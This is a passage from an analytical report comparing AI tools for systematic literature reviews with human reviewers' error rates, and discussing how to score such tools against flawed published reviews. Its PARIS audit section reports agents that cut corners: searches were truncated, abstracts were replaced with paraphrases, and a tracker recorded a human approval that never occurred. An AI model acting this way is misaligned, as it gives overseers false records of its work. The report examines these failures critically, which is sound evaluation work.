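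| Language model | Method | Macro F1 | Eligible records missed, of 854 | Ineligible records kept, of 4,760 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | Plain prompt | 0.696 | 77 | 1,210 |
| gpt-6-luna | ReviewPilot | 0.766 | 97 | 780 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Plain prompt | 0.632 | 42 | 1,690 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | ReviewPilot | 0.776 | 109 | 715 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Plain prompt | 0.567 | 22 | 2,170 |
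| GLM-5.3-Flash | ReviewPilot | 0.757 | 77 | 870 |

The last two columns are reconstructed and approximate. On all three models, ReviewPilot missed more eligible records than the plain prompt did. It scored higher because it rejected more of the ineligible ones, which saves a good deal of reading. With gpt-6-luna, the researcher would open about 430 fewer irrelevant papers but lose 20 more eligible ones, a trade most review teams would refuse. AgentSLR fell between the two on both measures. The comparison probably favours ReviewPilot, because its developers say they refined the screening procedure using scores on these same records.

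On extraction, ReviewPilot scored less than two points above the plain prompt on F1, the usual measure. But 70 to 71 per cent of its values were both correct and accompanied by a quotation that the software could find in the paper, compared with 53 to 56 per cent for the plain prompt. The second improvement is more useful to someone who has to check the table.

Xue and colleagues also ran two complete reviews. The one on language models in biomedicine started from 3,000 records and ended with 1,341 studies, after the software failed to obtain 336 papers. The researchers inspected 22 screening decisions and the data from eight papers. They restored four studies that the screening agent had excluded and corrected three extracted values. Because they chose flagged records to inspect, these numbers don't give an error rate for the unchecked records.

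The second system, PARIS, goes further and writes the paper. *PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) describes a conductor agent, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, that starts 15 other agents in a fixed order. The agents communicate only through files in one folder, which also serves as the record for a checker. One agent turns a one-sentence research goal into search terms, and another queries the databases and logs each query. A third scores every record from 0 to 10 and accepts those scoring at least 4. Later agents analyse the accepted papers, write the draft and review it. At three checkpoints, a person rules on borderline records, decides whether the set of papers is good enough, and approves the outline. The second decision draws on a computed index of how balanced and connected the papers are, but this index depends heavily on its settings. One set of 100 papers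 scored 81.9 or 74.0 out of 100, depending on a single threshold.

Cruz and colleagues have not compared PARIS with any human review. Only the reviewer agent has judged its manuscripts, and the team gives those judgments little weight because the reviewer is a model of the same family as the agents that wrote the manuscripts. Instead, they audited two complete runs, and the audit shows how such a system fails in practice more clearly than a benchmark score would.

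In a run on AI methods for reviewing, the search agent took only the first five or six results of most queries in one database. It stored one-sentence paraphrases (median length 68 characters) instead of the abstracts, and the screening agent worked from these. Four files gave different counts of accepted papers (114, 117, 123 and 125), and the reviewer agent did not flag the discrepancy. The run tracker recorded that the user had approved the outline, but the outline file was still marked as awaiting approval, and the run log contained no decision.

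The other run, on chatbots and university students' learning, followed its instructions more closely, but the human check failed. When the software paused for a human decision on the borderline records, the researcher told the conductor to decide. It decided all 72 using a rule it had written, and went against the screening agent's recommendation on 15. PARIS has no way to distinguish a delegated decision from a human one.

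All of this was visible in the folder afterwards, but people had to compare the files to find it. The software's checks between stages mainly tested whether the expected file existed, and an agent that had ignored its instructions could still produce that file. Cruz and colleagues report that every fix they made during development replaced a general instruction with an explicit procedure. They now recommend recomputing every number in an AI-written report from the underlying data.

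### Tests by outsiders

All the scores so far come from the people who built the systems. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Systematic Reviews* is an outside test of the search stage. Elicit found an average of 37.9 per cent of the studies included in four finished reviews, while the original searches found 93.5 per cent. Elicit's precision was higher, at 39.6 per cent against 7.6 per cent, and it found some eligible studies that the original searches had missed. The test appears to predate the keyword search that Elicit added in 2026, so it is weak evidence about the current version. The company later reported 95 per cent, and the gap between the two results is wide enough that somebody outside the company should repeat the test.

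Elicit also cites checks by its users. One of them, the German consultancy VDI/VDE, found nine errors in 1,511 items extracted from studies of education, an error rate far below those in TrialMind's test. Elicit reported this figure itself and had an incentive to pick a favorable one.

*Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, by Kharawala, Jindal and colleagues, reports a much larger evaluation that covers most stages of a review but none of the four systems. The two-year blinded programme compared AI output with reviews people had already completed. It mostly used general-purpose OpenAI models, from GPT-4 in 2023 to o3-mini in 2025. All five researchers work at Bridge Medical Consulting, a British firm. The programme is independent of the companies that sell review software, but the researchers appear to have set up the workflow they were scoring.

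| Stage | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Titles and abstracts | 20,594 records | "Practical" sensitivity 89–98%, specificity 68–89% |
| Full texts | 2,066 papers | Sensitivity at least 99%, specificity 6–22% |
| Data extraction | 51,352 data points | Completeness 85–98%, accuracy 98–100% |

"Practical" sensitivity counts only the records that ended up in the finished review, so the AI is not penalised for rejecting a paper that the human screeners had passed and later dropped. This is a fair measure of harm to the review, but it tends to give higher figures than ordinary recall. In extraction, values the AI leaves out seem to lower its completeness score but not its accuracy score, which helps explain how accuracy could come so close to 100 per cent.

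The full-text result means that the AI approved at least 78 per cent of the papers that the human reviewers had excluded. Kharawala and colleagues had tuned it to avoid missing relevant papers, and it did, but a person would still have to read nearly every paper.

Completeness was lower for studies with several subgroups, dense data or non-significant findings. The missing non-significant findings are the most worrying, because a meta-analysis that leaves out trials in which a treatment made no clear difference will tend to overestimate the benefit. Neither an accuracy score nor checking the extracted numbers against their sources would reveal these omissions. Kharawala and colleagues conclude that AI is a very strong aid to experts but cannot yet work as an independent agent.

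### What the designs share

The four systems divide the work in much the same places.

| Stage | TrialMind | Elicit | ReviewPilot | PARIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Model writes the query, user can edit it | Keyword queries plus semantic search | Model proposes, user reviews | Model writes and runs it |
| Screening | Model ranks, user selects | Model recommends, user can overrule | Model decides, user can overrule | Model decides, user rules on borderline cases |
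| Extraction | Model, with link to source | Model, with link to source | Model, with quotation and page | Scripts and model, mostly descriptive data |
| Synthesis | User pools the numbers | Model drafts a report | Model sorts studies into categories the user approves | Model writes a draft from an approved outline |

Each system turns the question into written criteria or search terms, passes the records through a fixed series of stages, and saves the result of every stage in readable form. The three most recent also give a reason for each screening decision. This design helps a supervisor trace a known error to its stage, but it does less to reveal unknown errors, since the model largely determines what the person sees. PARIS sends its user the records that the screening agent scored as borderline, and ReviewPilot flags an exclusion when it can't match the stated rule or find the quotation.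 If the model wrongly excludes a record with high confidence and an accurate quotation, the record is dropped without anyone looking at it. Even a flagged exclusion in ReviewPilot stands until somebody reverses it.

Human teams guard against this by having a second reviewer work independently. Elicit can be set up that way. In ReviewPilot and PARIS, one model screens each record once. Xue and colleagues say that their system should support Cochrane's independent procedures and that people should verify its output.

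As their developers describe them, none of the four systems rates the risk of bias in the included studies or grades the certainty of the evidence. Cruz and colleagues checked PARIS against the PRISMA checklist and found that it fully supports 8 of the 27 items and partly supports 11. Most of the unsupported items concern bias, effect sizes and certainty. Some other systems they list go further. otto-SR assesses risk of bias and has reproduced and updated a Cochrane issue of twelve reviews. meta-pipe, which is also built on Claude, continues through meta-analysis to GRADE ratings, but its developers published it without validation data. LUMEN, a team of 11 agents, agreed with published meta-analyses on the direction of the effect for 13 outcomes. This is a weak test, because a pooled estimate can have the right sign and still be twice as large as it should be.

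With any of the four, a person still has to judge how far to trust each study. The questions in RoB 2 cover details such as how the trial concealed the allocation of patients and who dropped out. Answering them means opening the papers, so a team that does this step properly will use up some of the time it saved on extraction.

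## Errors in published reviews: re-extraction studies and duplicate reviews

Most of the scores given above for AI systems measure agreement with a published review, so their value depends on how often the reviewers were right. Methodologists have tested this for about twenty years by going back to the trials and repeating parts of the reviews.

### Extracting the data a second time

Peter Gøtzsche and others published a well-known re-extraction study in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2007. They took 27 meta-analyses that reported a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. Reviewers use it to combine trials that measured the same thing on different scales. The team picked two trials at random from each meta-analysis, and two people independently extracted the data from them. *Frequency of data extraction errors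 and methods to increase data extraction quality*, a review of such studies, reports that the team counted a difference of more than 0.1 as an error, which is half of what researchers conventionally call a small effect. In 17 of the 27 meta-analyses, at least one of the two trials had an error. The team then reworked ten of these 17 in full and found that seven had a wrong pooled estimate. That is 26 per cent of the original 27, and the true share could be higher because the team reworked only ten in full.

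One common cause is confusing the standard error with the standard deviation, as described earlier for the blanket trials. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* covers 20 highly cited meta-analyses in strength and conditioning research. Five of them contained a total of 22 effects larger than three standard deviations, and 13 of those effects arose because the reviewers had used the standard error instead of the standard deviation.

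In the largest study, *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events* (2022), Xu, Yu and colleagues checked the data for 10,386 trials in the meta-analyses of 201 reviews that dealt only with harms. For each trial, they compared the number of events and participants in each of the two groups with the trial's publications, its registry entry and company websites. They could not reproduce the data for 1,762 trials (17 per cent). At least one of these trials appeared in 67 per cent of the 829 meta-analyses and 85 per cent of the reviews.

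| Type of error | Share of the 1,762 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 49% | 482 cases of heart failure instead of 68; 482 people had stopped treatment because of side effects |
| Ambiguous | 30% | 9 and 17 cases of heart failure, from a trial that reported only 14 cardiac events of any kind |
| Zero assumption | 13% | No severe infections, from a trial that did not report on them |
| Misidentification | 7% | One trial counted twice because two papers described it |
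| Mismatching | 2% | Group sizes of 53 and 55 entered the wrong way round |

Small mistakes matter more for rare harms than for common outcomes. If two people die in a group of 50 and one dies in another group of 50, the relative risk is 2. If a reviewer enters one death instead of two, the relative risk becomes 1, which means no difference.

Xu and colleagues recalculated 288 meta-analyses that contained errors, leaving out any with ambiguous errors because those have no known correct value. The effect changed by at least a fifth in 37 of them and changed direction in 10, and 19 gained or lost statistical significance. Most of the meta-analyses had none of these changes. Similarly, when a statistician checked one Cochrane group's reviews in an older study, about half contained errors, which changed the summary figures but none of the conclusions.

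Having two extractors did not clearly reduce errors. In 167 of the 201 reviews, the team said two people had extracted the data, and the odds of an error were about the same as in the other reviews (odds ratio 0.9, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 2.5). The interval is too wide to rule out a real benefit, and a claim in a methods section does not prove that two people worked independently. *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024) tested double extraction in a randomised trial with 100 postgraduate students and reached the conclusion in its title. Students are less experienced than most review teams, but many published reviews rely on them.

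### Errors in screening

Screening errors are harder to measure, because a wrongly rejected record leaves little trace. Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, used the software logs of an American review centre, whose staff and collaborators had screened 139,467 records for 25 reviews over seven years. Two people judged each abstract independently, and a record went on to full-text reading if either passed it. The researchers counted a decision as an error if it disagreed with the final list of included studies, and found an average error rate of 10.76 per cent.

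Most of that figure must come from records that a screener passed and the team later dropped, so it is not the share of eligible studies that reviewers lose. At least one screener passed 18.07 per cent of the records, but only 5.48 per cent ended up in the reviews. A wrong exclusion appears in the logs only when one screener rejected an eligible record and the other passed it. There can therefore be at most one for each eligible record, or 2.7 per cent of all decisions. That leaves about 8 points, or three quarters of the errors, for the records later dropped. Screeners are supposed to pass doubtful records, and an abstract often lacks the detail needed to settle the matter.

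The more serious error, in which both screeners reject an eligible record, doesn't appear in the logs because the record leaves the process and is never counted as an error. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* summarises three older experiments in which individual screeners found between 47 and 90 per cent of the eligible records, while pairs missed an estimated 0 to 1 per cent. If two screeners each miss 10 per cent of eligible records for unrelated reasons, the pair will miss 1 per cent. But if they miss records for the same reason, for example because an abstract doesn't mention the outcome, the pair's miss rate rises towards 10 per cent.

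### Repeating the calculation, then the review

The REPRISE project, led from Monash University in Australia, has tested several steps of the same group of reviews, which came from a sample of 300 that appeared in November 2020. Page, Moher and colleagues (2021) published the plan in advance in *The REPRISE project*.

*Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions* (Nguyen, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) tested only the final calculation. The researchers recalculated the first meta-analysis in each review from the review's own numbers and did not check those numbers against the trials, so a review with a reversed sign in its data table would have passed. They assumed that 175 of the 296 usable reviews would reproduce, because these contained a chart from Cochrane's own software that nearly always displays the data and the method. Of the other 121, they matched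 the estimate and the width of its confidence interval to within 10 per cent in 104, failed to in 7, and lacked usable data for 10. No recalculated result differed in direction or in whether the confidence interval included the value for no effect.

The other study, *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026), covered more steps on fewer reviews. It used ten reviews with unusually complete reporting and at most ten studies in the first meta-analysis. Two information specialists, each with more than 25 years' experience, reran the 43 database searches for which the original team had reported the number of results. One specialist's record count differed from the original by more than 10 per cent in 25 searches, and the other's did in 21. The specialists' counts also differed from each other by more than 10 per cent in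 14 of 45 searches. The likely causes were mostly typing errors in the queries, undeclared limits and different default settings on the platforms.

Two experienced reviewers then screened the full texts, extracted the data and calculated the first meta-analysis, without having seen the results. Eight of their ten meta-analyses differed from the original by more than 10 per cent, either in the estimate or in the width of its interval. One also differed in statistical significance, but only because the replicators had wrongly excluded a study after the coordinator failed to pass on all of the eligibility criteria. After both sides had compared their work and the replicators had corrected their own mistakes, five of the ten still differed by more than 10 per cent, but none differed in direction or significance. This result depended on how the replicators handled two doubtful sets of data. When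 these were handled the other way, one of the ten estimates lost its significance and another reversed direction.

The design also favoured agreement, because the replicators were given the papers that the original team had included or listed as excluded, so they could not find trials that the original search had missed. Ford and others (2010), whose study Hamilton and colleagues summarise, found missed trials when they redid eight reviews of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome. Six of the reviews had missed 22 eligible trials and included 35 ineligible ones. Correcting all the errors changed the statistical significance of 4 of the 16 meta-analyses.

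### Two reviews of the same trials

Two 2013 reviews of the same data show how much reviews can vary for reasons other than data extraction. Both assessed rhBMP-2, a laboratory-made protein that stimulates bone growth. Surgeons use it to fuse vertebrae instead of grafting bone from the patient's hip. Critics had accused researchers paid by the manufacturer, Medtronic, of playing down the protein's harms in their trial reports. Medtronic agreed to release the individual patient records from its trials to Yale University, which commissioned teams at the University of York and Oregon Health & Science University to review them. Both teams received the records of 17 trials, and neither knew the other's methods or findings until publication.

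Low, Ross and colleagues (2017) compared the York and Oregon reviews in *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials of recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein-2 (rhBMP-2)*. The teams' eligibility criteria and their estimates for most outcomes and side effects were broadly similar. But York found a small, statistically significant benefit from rhBMP-2, while Oregon found no advantage over a bone graft.

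The main reason is how they grouped the trials. Surgeons can reach the spine from the front or the back, and the York team (Simmonds and colleagues) pooled trials of all approaches. On a disability scale from 0 to 100, patients given rhBMP-2 scored 3.5 points better after two years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.5 to 6.5. The Oregon team (Fu and colleagues) concentrated on separate analyses for each approach, which have fewer patients and therefore wider intervals. Suppose the York data fell into three groups of equal size, each with the same 3.5-point benefit. Each group's standard error would be √3 times as large, and its interval would run from about −1.7 to 8.7. All three analyses would then report no significant difference, from the same patients and with the same average effect. (This illustrates the mechanism; Oregon's own figures were different.)

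The teams also differed on cancer. Oregon reported 3.45 times the risk at two years (confidence interval 1.98 to 6.00). York estimated 1.98 times the risk (0.86 to 4.54) and called the evidence inconclusive. The two intervals overlap a good deal, both teams stressed how few cases there were, and neither found a significant increase at four years. Still, a doctor who read only the Oregon review would have been more worried than one who read only York's.

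Rereading the records cannot settle these differences, because both teams had access to them. Pooling all the approaches requires assuming that rhBMP-2 works much the same way in each operation, while analyzing them separately avoids that assumption but gives less certain results. York called the benefit it found clinically insignificant, so the teams disagreed less in practice than their headline findings suggest. But an AI system that reported a statistically significant benefit would be right if York's review were the reference standard and wrong if Oregon's were.

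The Oregon team also concluded that the early journal articles had misrepresented the benefits and harms through selective reporting. A reviewer could copy every number correctly from such articles and still mislead readers, and an AI system scored against that review would get a perfect score for reproducing its misleading results.

### Mistakes, unreported choices and judgement

A plain mistake is one that somebody can prove by opening the paper, such as the 482 cases of heart failure. In Xu's classification, these are the numerical, mismatching and misidentification errors. They affect 1,015 trials, or about 10 per cent of the total, compared with 17 per cent for all types of error.

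In the other 747 cases, the reviewers made a choice or an assumption and did not report it. Xu and colleagues counted numbers they could not trace as errors, though they acknowledged that these might be correct. The same problem arises when a trial offers several usable results for one outcome. Tendal, Nüesch and colleagues (2011) studied this in Cochrane reviews in *Multiplicity of data in trial reports and the reliability of meta-analyses*. *Standardised mean difference in meta-analyses*, a doctoral thesis from the Nordic Cochrane Centre, reports that such multiplicity is frequent and that disagreements between people extracting data from the same trials are often larger than the effects of commonly used treatments. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* separates "errors" from "differences of selection" in its title for this reason. The three reviews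 covered the same eight studies of hip replacement. Between 8 and 42 per cent of the data differed from the researchers' own extraction, depending on the outcome and the review, but the pooled relative risks differed by no more than 0.05.

Hamilton and colleagues sorted the 27 differences between their extractions and the original reviewers' by cause. Nine came from software, seven from reading values off graphs, seven from review reports that did not specify which result to take, and three from plain mistakes by the reviewers. One had no known cause. The paper compares the 3 in 27 with Xu's 17 per cent, but the first is a share of disagreements and the second a share of trials. Three errors in the 40 reports that both Hamilton's team and the original reviewers extracted is 7.5 per cent, which is close to the 10 per cent of plain mistakes in Xu's data.

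The checker can also be wrong. The replicators disagreed with the original reviewers on 13 of 185 full-text decisions, and after discussion changed their own answer in 10 of the 13. Anyone who treats a disagreement as proof of an error in the review, as enthusiasts for an AI system may, will often be mistaken.

If a published review contains a plain mistake, the marker should correct the standard. If the reviewers did not report how they chose a result, the marker should accept any value that the protocol permits. For example, if a trial measured insomnia on two questionnaires and the protocol did not rank them, an AI that used a different one from the reviewers has done nothing wrong. Some judgements, such as whether to pool surgical approaches, have no single right answer, so the marker can only check whether the AI stated its choice and gave a defensible reason.

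### Scoring against an imperfect standard

How a flawed standard affects a system's score depends on whether the system makes the same mistakes as the reviewers. Suppose 100 studies are truly eligible for a review, and the published version includes 80 of them and no others. Each system in the table selects only eligible studies.

| System | Eligible studies found | Of these, in the standard | Measured recall | Measured precision |
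|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds everything | 100 | 80 | 100% | 80% |
| Misses 20, unrelated to the standard's misses | 80 | 64 | 80% | 80% |
| Misses 20, half of them also missing from the standard | 80 | 70 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Misses exactly the same 20 as the standard | 80 | 80 | 100% | 100% |

The perfect system scores 80 per cent for precision because the marker treats 20 of the studies it found, which the reviewers missed, as false selections. The system in the last row missed the same 20 and gets an F1 of 1.00, against 0.89 for the system that found everything.

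In general, let *s* be the share of eligible studies that the standard contains, *a* the share that the system finds, *b* the share found by both, and *p* the system's true precision. If the standard contains no ineligible studies,

measured recall = b ÷ s

measured precision = p × b ÷ a

When the misses are unrelated, *b* equals *a* × *s*. Measured recall is then *a*, which is correct, but measured precision is *p* × *s*, which is too low. When the two miss the same studies, *b* is larger and both measures rise, which makes measured recall too high.

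Human reviewers and AI systems are likely to miss some of the same studies. A trial is hard for both to find if it appeared in an obscure journal or its abstract omits the outcome. Many tests also give the system only the records that the original team's search returned. Neither the team nor the system can then select a study that the search missed, and the measured recall covers only screening, not the whole review. Contamination also leads to shared misses, because a model that repeats the published list of included studies repeats its omissions.

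Ineligible studies in the standard have the opposite effect, lowering measured recall. If the standard contained the 80 correct studies and 10 ineligible ones, a perfect system would reject those 10 and score 80 ÷ 90, or 89 per cent. Ford's team found more wrong inclusions than omissions, so this is a realistic worry.

Experts can correct the measured precision by checking every study that the system selected and the review lacks. This matters for systems such as otto-SR, which found eligible studies missing from Cochrane reviews. But adding the confirmed studies to the standard biases measured recall upward, because the system found every study that is added. In the second row of the table, the experts would confirm 16 extra studies, the standard would grow to 96, and measured recall would rise from 80 to 83 per cent. The standard would still lack the four studies that neither the review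 nor the system found. Finding them requires another search, preferably by people using different methods from both the original team and the system.

A method that biologists use to count animals can roughly estimate how many studies remain unfound. It estimates the total number of studies by multiplying the sizes of the two lists and dividing by their overlap. In the second row this gives 80 × 80 ÷ 64 = 100, which is correct. In the third row it gives 91, because shared misses make the lists look more complete than they are, and no calculation on the two lists alone can detect this.

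Extraction scores behave similarly. Treat each trial's four numbers as one item, and suppose the standard is wrong on 9 per cent of items, roughly the rate of numerical and mismatching errors in Xu's data. A perfect extractor would agree with the standard on only 91 per cent of items. An extractor that is right 95 per cent of the time would agree on about 86 per cent if its errors seldom coincide with the reviewers'. If a system agrees on 97 per cent, it must have given the same wrong answer as the reviewers on at least 6 per cent of items. It may have misread the same confusing tables or copied the review. A marker who knows the standard's error rate can use agreement this high as a test for contamination.

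### Which parts of a review can still serve

The final calculation is the most reliable part of a published review. Given the table of trial results and the method, a marker can recompute the pooled estimate in seconds, and Nguyen's results suggest that it will nearly always match the published one. The calculation is also the least useful part for testing AI, since ordinary software already does it.

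The list of included studies works well for measuring recall. After discussion, only 3 of the 185 full-text decisions in Hamilton's study remained in dispute, although those reviews were unusually well reported. Markers should still check a sample for ineligible studies and for trials that appear twice. A study's absence from the list is much weaker evidence that it is ineligible. Screeners' individual decisions on abstracts are a poor standard because screeners pass many records that the team later drops. The number of records a search returned is useless as a standard.

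Extracted numbers can serve as reference answers once someone has checked them against the papers, which is quicker when the review records the page or table each number came from. If nobody has checked them, common outcomes such as questionnaire scores from clear tables are a better choice than counts of rare side effects or values read from graphs.

In Hamilton's main comparison, the size of the pooled effect was less reliable than its direction. A marker could grade systems on direction, but many will get it right, so it does little to distinguish good systems from mediocre ones. Grading on size is a stricter test and needs more reliable reference answers. The supervision experiment proposed earlier allows the same margin as Gøtzsche's team, a tenth of a standard deviation, and published reviews missed it often enough to justify that experiment's use of two extractors and an adjudicator.

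## otto-SR and twelve Cochrane reviews: settling disagreements

An AI system that works on the same question as a human team will select some studies that the team left out, and somebody has to decide whether those studies belong in the review. This problem arose when otto-SR redid twelve Cochrane reviews. The original reviews included 64 studies, and otto-SR found 114. Christian Cao of the University of Toronto leads the project. In June 2025 he, Rohit Arora and colleagues posted the study as a preprint titled *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, which they later revised.

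### The workflow and its four tests

A promotional page for the first version of the otto-SR study, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, describes the workflow. The user uploads the records from the database searches. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash converts the papers from PDF into structured text, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 screens the abstracts and then the full texts, and OpenAI's o3-mini extracts the data for the analysis. The workflow can run with or without people taking part. The revised study adds risk-of-bias ratings.

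Cao and colleagues tested the system in four phases, each with its own reference standard.

| Phase | Task | Material | Reference standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Screening | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | The original teams' decisions after full-text reading |
| 2 | Data extraction | 4,495 data points from 495 studies in 7 reviews | The original teams' data, after blinded adjudication |
| 3 | Risk of bias | 345 studies from 12 reviews | The original teams' ratings, after blinded adjudication |
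| 4 | Repeating and updating the main analysis | 146,276 records for 12 Cochrane reviews | The original pooled results, with two people reviewing every discrepancy |

Graduate-level researchers did the same work in the first two phases for comparison. In screening, otto-SR had 96.7 per cent recall and 97.9 per cent specificity. The researchers, following the usual two-person procedure, had 81.7 per cent recall and 98.1 per cent specificity. At these rates, otto-SR would find 48 of the 50 eligible records in the blanket search and keep about 209 ineligible ones, while a human pair would find 41 and keep about 189.

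An error rate of only 2.1 per cent produces those 209, because nearly all the records are ineligible. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* measured the same effect with six older models. On a balanced set of 800 abstracts, the best precision was 0.927. On the 119,695 records from repeated searches for 23 Cochrane reviews, the best combinations of model and prompt had a precision between 0.004 and 0.096, although their recall stayed between 0.756 and 1.000. If otto-SR's rates from phase 1 held in phase 4, it would have kept about 3,070 ineligible records for the human checkers to reject, along with 110 eligible ones, a precision of 3.5 per cent.

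The researchers' recall of 81.7 per cent looks low beside the older experiments in which pairs of screeners missed an estimated 0 to 1 per cent of eligible records. One possible reason is that the reference standard was the decision after full-text reading, so a study lost at either stage counts as a miss. A pair that lost a tenth of the remaining eligible studies at each stage would have a recall of 81 per cent. The researchers also had to apply other people's criteria, and if they read an ambiguous criterion differently from the original team, their decision counted as an error. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* also found low human recall, with a best figure of 77.5 per cent.

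otto-SR extracted data with 93.1 per cent accuracy, and the researchers with 79.7 per cent. Over all 4,495 data points, those rates would mean about 310 errors for otto-SR and 910 for the researchers.

For risk of bias, Cao and colleagues report agreement with the reference standard as Gwet's AC2, a coefficient that allows for chance and can give partial credit for near misses. Its general form is

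AC2 = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

otto-SR scored 0.98 on RoB 2, 0.95 on the Newcastle-Ottawa scale for observational studies, and 0.74 on QUADAS-2, which covers studies of diagnostic tests. The last figure does not mean that 74 per cent of the ratings matched. Suppose that 70 per cent of ratings on a three-level scale are low, 20 per cent are in the middle and 10 per cent are high, and that a difference of one level earns half credit. Chance agreement is then 0.38, and a system that is one level off on a third of its ratings scores 0.73. A score of 0.98 on the same scale would mean that about 97 per cent of the ratings were identical. Cao and colleagues did not compare otto-SR with human raters in this phase, so we cannot tell whether trained reviewers would have agreed with the standard more often.

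### Missed by the authors or published later

The 50 extra studies that separate 114 from 64 could be ones the Cochrane reviewers overlooked or ones that appeared after their searches. Only overlooking a study is a mistake. Cao and colleagues both reproduced and updated the reviews, so their total may include both kinds. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page by a librarian, states that otto-SR identified 78 per cent more relevant studies than human screening. That figure comes from dividing 114 by 64, which counts every newer study as a human miss.

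The June 2025 abstract, which the librarian Gary Price (2025) reposted when the preprint appeared, was more specific. It gave a median of 2.0 eligible studies per review "likely missed by the original authors", with an interquartile range (the range of the middle half of the reviews) of 1 to 6.5. Twelve whole numbers with that median and those quartiles must add up to at least 39, if the quartiles were calculated by the default method in most statistical software. So if the developers used "missed" only for studies that existed when the original authors searched, most of the extra studies already existed then. If they used it for every study that the original authors lacked, we can't tell from the figure when the studies appeared. The revised abstract drops the phrase and gives only the totals.

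A checker could settle this study by study, starting by comparing the study's publication date with the date of the review's last search. If the study was published before the search, the checker can look in the review's lists of excluded studies, ongoing studies and studies awaiting classification, since the reviewers may have known about it and left it out for a stated reason. If it isn't listed, the checker can rerun the original search to learn whether the query missed the study or a screener rejected it.

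The developers' counts are not quite consistent. According to a second promotional page, also titled *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025), otto-SR found all 64 studies the Cochrane authors had included and 54 more, which makes 118, not 114. The abstracts may explain the difference, since they report that otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per review, with an interquartile range of 0 to 0.25. Twelve whole numbers can have an upper quartile of 0.25 only if nine of them are 0 and the other three are at least 1, so otto-SR wrongly excluded at least one study in each of three reviews. If it missed four studies in total, it found 60 of the 64 and 54 others, which makes 114. This is a reconstruction, but it would mean that the claim of 64 out of 64 is wrong.

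With the extra studies, two of the twelve reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. More data can make a result significant even when the effect stays the same. If the 50 extra studies were as informative on average as the original 64, the standard error would shrink to √(64 ÷ 114), or 75 per cent, of its former size. An effect that was 1.5 standard errors from zero would then be 2.0 from zero, just past the usual threshold of 1.96. The original authors would have been right to call it uncertain on the evidence they had. A loss of significance is more informative for a guideline panel, because it means the estimate has moved towards zero or the trials disagree more than before.

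### What changed between versions

Cao also presented the study, under the same title, at a May 2026 conference of ISPOR, a society for health economics research. The screening and extraction scores are the same in all three abstracts, but the accompanying claims differ.

| | Preprint, June 2025 | Conference, May 2026 | Revised preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| What otto-SR automates | The workflow from search to analysis | Screening and extraction | Screening, extraction and risk of bias |
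| Extra studies | Median of 2.0 per review, "likely missed" | 114 against 64 | 114 against 64 |
| Human check before the meta-analyses | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Two people verified the AI's output |
| Speed | Two days for 12 work-years | Two days for 12 work-years | No figure |
| Description of performance | "Superhuman", and able to work "autonomously" | "Superhuman" | "High" |

The third row matters most. The first abstract gave the impression that otto-SR had produced the changed conclusions by itself, but the revised abstract makes clear that the meta-analyses used its output only after two people had verified it. The meta-analyses therefore show what otto-SR can do with two checkers, but give little evidence of how far off the pooled estimates would have been without the checkers.

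The speed claim was also generous. *Why can't Epidemiology be automated (yet)?* (2025) points out that the 12 work-years figure assumes one year for each review. At the median of 1,110 hours from the older study of labour, twelve reviews would take a little over six years of full-time work. Even that overstates the saving, because the Cochrane reviewers had already framed the questions and written the criteria, and otto-SR repeated only the primary analysis of each review.

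### Who settles a disagreement

An adjudicator must know the subject and the methods well enough to apply the protocol, and should preferably have no stake in the result. A developer may want the machine to do well, and the original reviewers may want to defend their work. Commonly, two people judge each case separately and a third decides where they differ.

The judges should not know which answer came from the AI. A judge who expects AI to invent numbers will look harder for faults in its answer, while one who has just read that it outperforms people may be too lenient. Cao and colleagues describe the adjudication in phases 2 and 3 as blinded. For phase 4, their abstract mentions review by two people but not blinding.

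Blinding a judge to which answer came from the machine is fairly easy for extracted numbers. An assistant can remove the quotations and page references that usually accompany a machine's answer and present the two values in random order. Blinding is harder for included studies, because a judge who receives only the 50 studies missing from the review knows that the machine selected all of them. The assistant could mix in studies that only the review authors selected, some that both sides selected, and some that both rejected. A judge who approves obviously ineligible studies from this mixture is probably too lenient with the rest.

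A judge who starts by choosing between two extracted numbers works faster than one who first extracts the number from the paper, but is more likely to assume that one of the two is right. That assumption holds for yes-or-no disagreements over eligibility, provided the protocol is clear, but two extracted numbers can both be wrong. For example, one side may have entered the result from week eight and the other the standard error, when the protocol asked for the standard deviation at week twelve.

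There are three main verdicts, which the blanket review can illustrate.

- The machine is wrong. It included a trial in which people used the blanket for three weeks, although the protocol requires four.
- The authors are wrong. They missed an eligible trial in Portuguese, or entered a result with the wrong sign.
- The protocol is unclear, as with the four-week trial in which a third of the participants stopped early.

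If a judge forces a decision when the protocol is unclear, the score becomes noisier, and if the judge always favours the same side, it also becomes biased. It is better to report a range. If a system selects 100 studies, of which judges find 88 eligible, 7 ineligible and 5 unclear, its precision is between 88 and 93 per cent. The unclear cases also show the review team which criteria need rewriting.

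### Errors that both sides make

Judges usually see only the items on which the machine and the review differ, because checking everything would take too long. Researchers who evaluate medical tests call this shortcut discrepant analysis. It favours a machine that makes the same mistakes as the review.

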